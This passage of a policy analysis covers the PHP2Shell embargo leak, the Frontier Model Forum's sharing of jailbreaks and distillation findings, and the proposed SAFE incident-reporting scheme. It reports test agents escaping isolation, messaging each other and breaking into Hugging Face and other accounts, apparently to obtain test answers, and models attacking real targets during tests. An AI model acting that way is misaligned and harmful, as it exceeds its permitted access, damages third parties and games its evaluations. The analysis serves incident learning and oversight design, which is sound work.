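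AI tools ended the stalemate in 2026. The Foundation had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, then joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme through which the security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a reliable way to run code using the 2024 flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz sent another report on 24 August. Daniel Scherzer, a PHP release manager interviewed for PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), objected to the idea that AI had simply "found" the bug, because people had known of it for two years and lacked the time to fix it. Someone using AI tools then showed that the theoretical weakness could be exploited in practice.

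The Foundation made the fix its top priority from 11 August, and people eventually worked on it around the clock. It gave the patch to software distributors in advance, under embargo, and planned to publish on 22 October. The flaw stayed secret for ten weeks, a long time given how many parties knew about it.

On 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the two flaws' reference numbers began circulating online. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the first public mention to a post on the forum Hacker News, which cited "a reliable source" and gave the planned date. The user later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, he wanted to alert other administrators and did not know about the embargo. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws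 were real.

The Foundation said that two organisations bound by the embargo had made things worse (quoted in Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped others to develop attacks. Early on 21 October, Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, released versions that contained the fix, so anyone could study it while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

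OpenBSD had done something similar in 2017, releasing a fix for a flaw in Wi-Fi encryption about seven weeks before the public announcement. Mathy Vanhoef, who found the flaw, had agreed to the early release but later regretted it, and said he would notify OpenBSD closer to the end of future embargoes. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* points out that defensive measures can reveal a flaw if some recipients deploy them early. Scherzer had the fix before the public did, but left his own PHP website unpatched because people had trusted him with the fix only to help release PHP.

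The Foundation brought publication forward by one day but could not release at once because the fix was still being packaged. Scherzer pushed the changes for four supported versions at 13:35 UTC on 21 October, and the team also provided source code for three older ones. Some volunteers who prepare PHP for major Linux distributions had to interrupt their holidays. One of the podcast's hosts helped patch PHP's website before the announcement so that it would stay up under the extra load.

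For the roughly 22 hours between the leak and the fix, administrators had few ways to protect their sites. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects suggested changes to PHP's settings but also includes a warning from core developer Gina Peter Banyard that "the only mitigation is patching". Security advisers told organisations that could not patch to consider going offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. The British government ordered dozens of official websites offline (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*), and Greig counted hundreds of sites taken down worldwide.

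The outsider's comparison in the last section can include going offline as a workaround. Going offline prevents nearly all break-ins, but the outage is itself a loss. A council that closes an information page for a day loses little, while an online shop might lose more from closing than it would expect to lose from an attack.

Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, before the leak and four days before the patches, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). The attempt could have come from an attacker who found the flaw independently, from an earlier leak that nobody noticed, or from an insider testing an attack. PHP's release managers had seen no sign of successful attacks before the release.

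Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell multiplied after the patches were released. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation on 26 October. One research laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, and 171 of those addresses were sending actual malicious code. Adel Karimi of Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys he had configured to make the attack easy. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency. Trail of Bits, which had also audited PHP, said it had an attack that worked on ordinary configurations, but kept it private.

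Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries and entered a network connected to the US government. If the report is correct, there were victims, though still far fewer than many had feared.

**Whether people overreacted.** Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether October was a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The low number of known victims doesn't settle this, because it is partly the result of sites closing or patching quickly. Attackers also found the flaws hard to exploit reliably, which suggests that some sites could have stayed up, but nobody knew that on 20 October. On the information available then, closing a site for a day was reasonable if it held sensitive data or few people needed it.

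The embargo as a whole seems to have gone better than its last two days. If Calif had published on 11 August, every PHP site would have had to choose between shutting down and running exposed for up to ten weeks. The leak shortened the embargo by one day and gave many organisations an anxious afternoon and night.

On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left by the original PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw became public two days after the October patches but was not patched until November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Administrators can switch off the affected feature, which tracks upload progress, so a public warning without a patch was more useful than it would have been in August.

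PHP's security team is moving from consensus to majority decisions, and the Foundation says that a serious flaw with no agreed fix would now reach its leadership much sooner. These changes address the two-year delay, which mattered more than the leak because a prompt fix in 2024 would have ended the embargo before AI tools made the flaw easy to exploit.

### How long a secret is now worth keeping

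Independent discovery is older than AI, as Heartbleed and Meltdown show, but researchers used to think it was fairly rare. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put the figure at 15% to 20%. Even at 20% a year, the chance of rediscovery during a 28-day embargo is under 2%, far below the roughly 23% that would defeat the 50-member embargo in the earlier example.

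Three organisations reported the same root cause in PHP within 13 days. This case doesn't give a general rate of rediscovery, because all three were examining the same prominent software with similar tools, and Calif was doing so by arrangement. Flaws in obscure software may still go unnoticed for years. For popular open-source code, however, the old estimates of rediscovery are probably far too low, and a finder should now assume that others will soon find the same flaw.

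A second limit is that a patch can reveal the flaw it repairs, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. Language models speed up this comparison. The security firm Mandiant estimated that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI.

Several cases from 2026 were even faster. MacDonald's *Field Notes* describes 17 days of probing before the makers of cPanel, a tool for managing web servers, disclosed a flaw in it. MacDonald's *Magento PolyShell* reports attacks on online shop software within hours. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* describes similarly rapid attacks after researchers disclosed a flaw in WordPress, the publishing software.

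| Software, 2026 | What observers saw | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Magento, March | Attacks on real sites | Within hours of disclosure |
| cPanel, April | Probing | From 17 days before disclosure |
| WordPress, July | Public attack tools, then scanning | Tools within hours of disclosure |
| PHP, October | An attempt on a decoy server | Four days before the patches |
| PHP, October | Confirmed break-ins on favourable decoys | Within five days after the patches |

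People wrote about these cases because attackers moved quickly, so they are weak evidence about the average flaw. The rows also measure different things, and a scan or a published tool is far from a successful attack. With PHP2Shell, AI gave attackers a quick start on a difficult flaw but not a dependable exploit overnight. Jake Knott of watchTowr said that after nearly a week of "the entire industry throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", meaning paying for AI models to work on it, the answer on reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was still "a firm 'No.'"

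The two limits require different changes. Faster rediscovery is a reason to fix vulnerabilities sooner, but only more developers can make that possible. PHP needed ten weeks to produce a fix with people working full time, so a strict 14-day limit would have forced publication without one. Meanwhile, its security team had dealt with more than 100 reports since July that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

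Faster reading of patches affects the last stage of an embargo, when distributors have the repair and the public does not. Every extra day at this stage gives someone a chance to ship the repair early, as Chainguard did, or to mention the release date to a friend. Distributors need days rather than weeks to build and test their packages, and then they need to release them at the same hour. The linux-distros limit of 14 days was designed for human attackers and may now be longer than necessary for a flaw whose repair is already finished.

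Many systems will stay unpatched even when a release is well timed. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch. When a flaw is published, attackers learn about it, but the owners of these systems get no repair they can readily install. For them, a shorter embargo only means that attackers learn about the flaw sooner.

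## Closed sharing among frontier developers

A Linux distributor can stop keeping a flaw secret once it has shipped the fix. Frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models, also hold findings with no such end point, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' models or evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They can share these under contract in a closed group of a few peers, who admit one another based on technical capability and set no date for telling anyone else.

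The main example is the agreement that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining its scope and legal protections. The FMF had also tested the idea on material already public. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the FMF helped alert researchers at the other companies.

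### Whom it admits and what it covers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The sharing agreement is separate from membership. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to Congress as the FMF's executive director, called it a voluntary "side agreement" to which all six members belong. To join the FMF itself, a company must meet the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*:

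- evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale;
- a safety record, including published guidelines for assessing risks, internal reviews that can delay or stop a release, and support for outside evaluations;
- a commitment to take part in the FMF's work and help fund it for at least three years.

The founders set a high capability threshold. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities "currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excludes developers whose models only match the leading ones, and the threshold rises with every release.

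The linux-distros list selects members by their record of fixing flaws, which is a fair guide to what they would do with a warning. The FMF's safety criteria partly serve the same purpose, but it also has a capability requirement. A careful developer whose models are slightly behind the leaders' could fail that requirement even if its users were exposed to the same jailbreaks.

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

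- **Vulnerabilities** that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** of unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it, including who the attackers may be and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

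The FMF describes these as matters unique to frontier AI. The flaw in the hypothetical model-serving library was an ordinary software flaw, so it would probably fall outside the agreement. Agents that attack real targets during tests are harder to classify. A member could report that its model is capable of such an attack, because autonomy is on the list. But the three categories don't explicitly cover an account of how the accident happened, although the FMF regards voluntary sharing as the right channel for near misses.

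The FMF defends the narrow scope by arguing that well-defined subjects bring together the staff who build the defences, while open-ended schemes overwhelm them with reports of little value. Open-source maintainers have been overwhelmed by reports, which supports this argument.

Unlike Microsoft's programme and linux-distros, the FMF has announced no timetable. Its public descriptions of the agreement don't include a deadline for telling other members or a date for telling the public.

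### What members may do with a warning

Members may use what they learn only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief. The forum does not list forbidden uses, so the last column below gives examples inferred from the brief's wording.

| Permitted purpose | What members may do | A use that seems to fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection and build profiles of attackers | Identifying a rival's customers in order to win them over |
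| Safe development of models | Create training data that closes known safety gaps | Making a model better at ordinary coding |
| Incident response | Prepare for particular threats in advance | Planning for a rival's product launch |
| Model evaluations | Test for safety and security risks | Measuring how a rival's model compares in general ability |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks | Advertising that a rival's defences are weaker |
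| Safety research | Advance research and help independent evaluations | Finding ways to run models more cheaply |
| Safety guidance | Inform internal policy and compliance on safety and security | Setting prices |
| Monitoring and detection | Spot anomalous behaviour, intrusion or misuse | Tracking users for advertising |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in the member's own systems | Probing a competitor's systems |

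Some likely uses are harder to classify. A member that sells security software could build a shared warning into a product, which would both serve security and earn money. None of the nine purposes expressly includes warning customers, although a member that blocks an attack on its own model also protects its customers.

The limits are also hard to enforce. If one member reports that its unreleased model has become alarmingly good at finding software flaws, the others learn about its commercial progress as well as the danger. They can promise not to use the commercial information, but nobody can easily tell whether it influenced a later decision about what to build. A recipient could reduce the problem by keeping such reports within its safety team.

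### What members owe one another

Members pay dues but share information voluntarily. The FMF says they have done so in all three categories, which fits Gal-Or and Ghose's optimistic model better than Gordon and colleagues' more pessimistic one. But outsiders don't know how much each company contributed, so they can't tell whether some are free-riding.

Members can also take a finding outside the FMF. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a fellow FMF member, called US officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials. By the next night, the government had imposed export controls and users had lost access to the model. The FMF lists jailbreaks among its examples of what members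 should share, but neither company has said publicly whether Amazon used the FMF's channel.

The companies also disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, would work on other models and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris of the security firm Luta Security, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access.

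Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* later argued that a shared standard of severity would help developers decide which jailbreaks to deal with first. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published one for cyber jailbreaks in November 2026. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a rating based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily someone can use it, and how easily someone can discover it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared it to CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws. The FMF is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December. Outsiders can use the scale, but publishing it does not give them the jailbreaks that members have exchanged.

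### What the first year produced

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) gives its fullest account of results in a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The update lists security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols among the things members have shared. The FMF has also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts (requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose) in biology and cybersecurity. In May the FMF called the first year's results "promising" and said they included concrete improvements at member firms.

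The jailbreak collections are probably the most useful item, because a technique that works on one model often works on others. A company that receives one can run every prompt against its own model, see which succeed, and train the model or adjust its filters to block them. Repeating the test afterwards would show how much the collection had helped.

The FMF has not published how many items members shared, how quickly they shared them, how many led to a fix, or how often a member declined to share something it had. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, wrote in 2025 that "details on implementation and use are unclear". The 2026 updates describe the permitted uses but add little about what members have done with the information.

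Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a collection of working jailbreaks would be useful to attackers. Publishing totals and average response times would reveal much less. The linux-distros list also handles dangerous secrets, but the flaws reported to it become public after the embargo, so outsiders can eventually judge how well it handled them. For now, the main evidence that the FMF's agreement works is the FMF's own description of it, which is enough to believe that sharing takes place but not to estimate how much harm it prevents.

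### The pilot with outside companies

In February 2026 the FMF said it intended to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement and was also exploring ways to share with governments. There is no public evidence that the pilot has begun, although a private trial is possible, and the FMF has not named a participant. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its standing page on the agreement, gave no sign of a pilot in June. The Forum's *Publications* listed no announcement of one by September, and its November release on jailbreak ratings did not mention one either.

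xAI, the developer of Grok, would be an obvious candidate. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence in 2025 that xAI systematically shared data on incidents or model failures with others in the industry. Admitting one more developer of that size would add little to the risk of a leak. In the earlier example, a seventh member raises it from about 3% to 3.4%. Trust may be a bigger obstacle, because every newcomer is another competitor that learns about the existing members' weaknesses.

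Three of the six members are planning another body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for reporting safety incidents, among other things, without government oversight. Its enforcement powers and its relationship to the FMF's agreement are still undecided.

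### The distillation exchange

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". The student acquires much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Companies routinely do this with their own models to produce smaller and cheaper versions.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is about people who distil models without permission. They might ask a model to write out its reasoning on many difficult science problems, then train their own model on the answers. They might also have the original model grade answers and explain its marks, which reveals how it judges good work. The FMF acknowledges that every method it describes also has innocent uses, so detection is difficult.

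Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun using the FMF to share information about distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. Two days later, FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, said that the companies had "announced plans" to cooperate against industrial espionage. The FMF's news list contains no such announcement, so Bloomberg's account seems safer. It also suggests that only half of the FMF's members were involved.

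Covert distillation can be seen as a security threat because a student model can acquire a teacher's skill at finding software flaws but not its training to refuse criminals. If the developer then publishes the student's weights, anyone can use that skill, and nobody can withdraw the weights. Meserole told Congress that this could help both hostile states and ordinary criminals attack critical infrastructure. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, another think tank, adds that distillation lets foreign developers avoid some of the effect of American chip export controls. On this reading, covert distillers are a threat in the agreement's sense because they gain unauthorised access to a model, and catching them is a permitted use.

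Some of these arguments are overstated. Meserole said that efforts to secure American infrastructure would be ineffective unless the country also tackled distillation, but a water company that repairs its control system is safer whichever model an attacker uses. He also noted that people have used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer accused of distilling American models, in cyberattacks. These attacks don't show how much distillation contributed to the models' usefulness to attackers.

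There is a case that this sharing is commercial. Bloomberg described the targets as competitors seeking an advantage, and a company's terms of service protect its business as well as the public. The FMF's list of abilities distillers want includes mathematics, general reasoning and image interpretation. Customers pay for these abilities, and most uses of them are harmless. A cheaper rival with the same abilities would hurt the three companies even if its safeguards were excellent.

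The FMF's definitions give this reading some support. The FMF counts distillation from an openly licensed model as authorised, even though the student model may have no safeguards. A distiller who broke a company's terms but added strong safeguards could still trigger a warning. Whether distillation triggers a warning therefore depends more on permission than on how dangerous the student model is.

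The companies can reasonably reply that they see only the queries, so when they detect a distillation attempt, they can't know what safeguards the student model will have. The models they keep closed are also often the ones whose abilities would be most dangerous to copy. Secrecy makes sense too, because distillers who learned which patterns led to their detection would change those patterns.

Both readings are partly right, and which one fits better depends on what the companies share. Warnings about hidden networks of accounts extracting cyberattack skills fit the agreement's purpose well. Warnings that a competitor is copying general mathematical ability through paid accounts mostly protect revenue. The companies could separate the two by limiting the exchange to covert access or to capabilities of concern, but they have not said whether they do. A narrower rule would also reduce the damage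 from mistakes. A researcher who uses a model to grade answers for an innocent project can resemble a distiller, and a shared warning could cut that researcher off from three companies' models instead of one.

Even the FMF considers the legal position unsettled. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow companies to share, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

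## Open membership with a duty to report

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) admits a handful of companies and lets each decide what to share. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would instead admit almost any organisation that builds, runs or studies AI systems, but require members to report their own failures.

A duty to report addresses the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues described. But companies can avoid the duty by not joining, and those that would have to report the most failures have the strongest reason not to join.

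### The alliance and its draft

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes openly available AI models and security tools, formed on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members. It had more than 120 by 4 August, when it published the SAFE draft for comment. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, and other members included BlackRock, Intel and Visa. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined. Amazon and Microsoft, which also belong to the FMF, were contributing code.

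The draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. The hypothetical hospital would probably qualify.

Joining the alliance does not yet oblige anyone to report anything. On its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance asks members to contribute tools, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for policymakers. The duty to report would apply only to SAFE's own members, so the figure of 120 measures interest in the alliance and is little evidence of willingness to disclose failures. In early September the site still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Since then there has been no public sign that SAFE has begun taking reports, or that any of the three absent companies has joined.

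### What members would have to report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three kinds of reportable incident:

- an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- an AI system breaches confidential information;
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also have to report certain near misses, which the FMF would leave to voluntary sharing. One example might be an agent that got onto the internet against its developer's wishes but touched nobody else's system.

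The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A mistaken belief that the target was a simulation may explain an incident, but the member must still report it. This rule fits a case Anthropic disclosed four days before the draft appeared, in which three of the company's models attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. The rule is also practical, because investigators can usually establish that an agent entered a system, but it is much harder to prove what the model was trying to do.

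Whether an incident gets reported may not depend on intent, but it does depend on what the operator knows. The third kind of incident begins only when an operator becomes suspicious, so a company that watches its agents closely will trigger it more often than one that hardly watches them. The other two kinds don't depend on suspicion, but a company still has to notice a break-in before it can report it.

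Near misses can be too numerous for members to report them all. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes a break-in by the company's agents that July, found that agents in one training run increasingly probed the limits of their test environment. If members reported every such probe, the exchange would receive far more reports than it could read, which is the FMF's objection to broad triggers, but if they reported only successful probes, it would miss the early signs. How useful the near-miss rule is will depend on where SAFE sets the threshold.

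After an incident, members would have to preserve nine categories of evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, its permissions and credentials, and any human approvals. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can monitor everything it does, would serve as a "flight recorder". TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents, points out that such a list also determines which incidents an institution can see. A member that kept no record of human approvals could not show whether anyone had authorised the agent's actions. The rule therefore works only if companies keep good logs before an incident.

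### Who learns what, and when

The draft sets a series of deadlines, most of which bring in a new group.

| Deadline | What the member does | Who newly learns of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations | Those whose systems or data the agent reached |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of data | Exposed customers |
| Four business days | Sends a first confidential report | SAFE |
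| 14 days | Issues a wider advisory, where warranted | Other customers |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual account, where appropriate | Everyone else |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs | Nobody new, if the public account has appeared |

Under SAFE, the organisations that the agent had harmed would hear first, whereas a software embargo usually starts with the people who can repair the flaw. Those harmed organisations can change passwords and look for damage without needing an embargo.

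The two systems could conflict if an agent had used a previously unknown flaw in a third company's software. That company might expect up to 90 days of secrecy while it wrote a fix, but the public account would be due in 30. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", so a member could presumably leave the flaw out or delay the account. A company that merely found publication embarrassing could use the same exception, since most serious incidents involve lawyers and an investigation.

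The timetable has no separate step for SAFE's other members. The exchange would study the confidential reports, look for safeguards that keep failing, and recommend improvements. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the official announcement, says that SAFE might also publish tests, detection rules and model configurations. Non-members could use these as easily as members, which is better for them than the FMF's arrangement but weakens the case for joining. A member would take on the duty to report and the work of meeting six deadlines, but receive much of the same guidance as a company that had stayed out.

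### Control over the findings

The Linux Foundation says no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings, and that its governing body should represent the whole AI field. The same procedures would apply to open and proprietary systems. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". An affected party could correct factual errors in a finding but could not veto the lessons SAFE drew from it.

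The right to correct facts protects companies from careless accusations, and the ban on vetoes stops a large member from suppressing an awkward conclusion. A factual correction will sometimes be hard to distinguish from an attempted veto. For example, a company could dispute that its monitoring "failed" and call this a factual correction, even though the lesson may depend on that word.

OpenAI or Anthropic might still doubt SAFE's neutrality. The alliance's website calls open models "foundational to secure AI", and several drafters sell security products or open software. The best-known incidents so far involved closed models from companies outside the alliance. A governing body with members from both open and closed developers would help, but closed developers would have to join the alliance first.

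### The comparison with aviation

SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can use it to report unsafe situations, including their own mistakes. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the reports, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, does not learn who reported.

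NASA also sends the reporter proof of filing. If the FAA later learns of the violation in some other way, a pilot can show this proof to avoid a fine or suspension, but only if the pilot filed within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and it cannot have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. Even if it waives the penalty, the FAA may record the violation.

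People have filed more than a million reports, and TinyFish says that nobody's identity has ever leaked. SAFE has no equivalent protection. Axios reports that the draft contains no formal safe harbour, a rule that shields those who report from penalties or lawsuits. The Linux Foundation says that SAFE would respect existing legal and regulatory obligations, so a regulator could still act against a company that had reported promptly. Pilots are usually safer if they report a mistake. Reporting to SAFE might earn a company some goodwill, but it would also put the company's failure in writing within four business days, before the company fully understood what had happened.

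Anonymity would also be harder to provide than in aviation, where altitude errors look much alike and thousands of pilots might have made any one of them. Only a few companies run large tests of cyberattack skills on unreleased models, so a finding about such a test would point to one of them even with the name removed.

The aviation system also relies on individuals, whereas SAFE's duties would fall on organisations. A mechanic can write to NASA without asking the airline, while an engineer who saw an agent misbehave would presumably have to persuade the company to report it.

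Boitano's flight-recorder comparison mixes two aviation institutions. NASA's system collects voluntary accounts of events that usually harmed nobody, and it does not handle accidents. In the United States, operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident, and the board's investigators read the flight recorder. SAFE would combine both functions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats a system's goal as a basic design choice. Paper Notes' summary of the paper gives the options as safety learning and accountability. SAFE would pursue learning through confidential near-miss reports and accountability through a 30-day public account. Members may be less frank in the confidential reports if they expect a public account to follow.

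Copying NASA's role would not be enough to attract members. Paper Notes describes a voluntary scheme for American railways that also involved NASA and drew 23 of about 800 railroads. The alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" on the draft. That is mildly encouraging, but most threat sharing concerns attacks on a company, whereas SAFE would ask companies to report harm their own systems did to others. Three of the companies most likely to be the subject of such reports were not members.

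### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they found a way out. Between about 9 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the test answers. OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's notices show who learned what and when.

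| Date, 2026 | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | Agents were leaving each other messages and had reached the internet without permission |
| By 8 July | JFrog, whose software OpenAI used in the tests | The agents had exploited a flaw in that software |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face's staff and law enforcement | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face |
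| 16 July | The public | The same, but not whose agent it was |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security team | There was unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 28 July | The public | The agents had also entered four accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI's full findings, and those of an independent investigation |

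Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. It advised all users to replace their access tokens. Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data and did not know which model had carried out the attack.

OpenAI discovered partly by accident that it was responsible for the attack. Willison (2026) reconstructs the contacts from a talk by OpenAI staff in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. After the notice of 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them.

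OpenAI (2026), the next day's public statement, gave preliminary findings and promised more. Pressure for details grew quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that on 24 July OpenAI said it would publish a technical report but gave no date. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the other services directly. The agents had only read data in two of the four accounts. The ongoing review had also found a few more accounts that models had entered during other tests. Under SAFE's rules, entering any of these accounts would probably count as unauthorised access to someone else's system, however little the agents did there.

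Some early public details were wrong. On 29 July, Hugging Face amended its report to make clear that nobody had compromised the cloud company Modal's own infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The agents had used an unsecured application that one of Modal's customers was running. On 30 July, Hugging Face also corrected its account of who had set up that application, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. SAFE's right of correction is for cases like Modal's, though the lesson about unsecured applications applies regardless of who owned the server.

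### The draft's deadlines applied to the case

None of SAFE's deadlines applied to OpenAI, because the alliance did not exist in July and OpenAI was not a member. The table shows how OpenAI would have done if the deadlines had run from 20 July, when it linked its agents to the break-in.

| Step | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Affected organisations | As soon as possible | Hugging Face knew the same day, but OpenAI was still notifying other account owners on 28 July |
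| Exposed customers | 23 July | OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data |
| Confidential report | 24 July | No exchange existed to receive one |
| Wider advisory | 3 August | OpenAI's public notices of 21 and 28 July did much of this job |
| Preliminary public account | 19 August | OpenAI published one on 21 July |
| Update on repairs | 18 October | OpenAI described its repairs on 26 August |

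OpenAI would have met most of these deadlines, some by weeks. The clearest doubt is whether the other account owners heard in time, since some may have waited more than a week. It is harder to judge whether Hugging Face would have met a 72-hour limit for telling its customers. The company warned every user on 16 July but did not publish findings about customer content until 27 July. The answer depends on when the evidence of exposure became "credible", which the company itself would have to judge.

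Most of the delay came before 20 July. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after its agents' activity caused an outage. If SAFE had counted that as a near miss, the confidential report would have been due on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The report probably would not have helped, because the leaders of OpenAI's response did not know about the agents' messages to each other, and nothing yet indicated that Hugging Face was a target.

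The team that saw the messages in late May had better information. If that team had reported within four business days, SAFE would have received the report in early June, about five weeks before the break-in, and other members could have checked how well they isolated their own agents. The duty to report might have helped more inside OpenAI, where someone would have had to decide whether the event was reportable and might have told the people who later handled the July outage.

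A reporting duty helps only if staff recognise a reportable event. OpenAI concedes in its full report that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams, an adviser to the security research firm, calls OpenAI's failure to add monitoring once it knew that agents were exploiting its software "nothing short of negligence". IANS recommends that companies decide in advance when unexpected behaviour by an agent becomes an incident. SAFE's list of reportable events could give members a common starting point for that decision.

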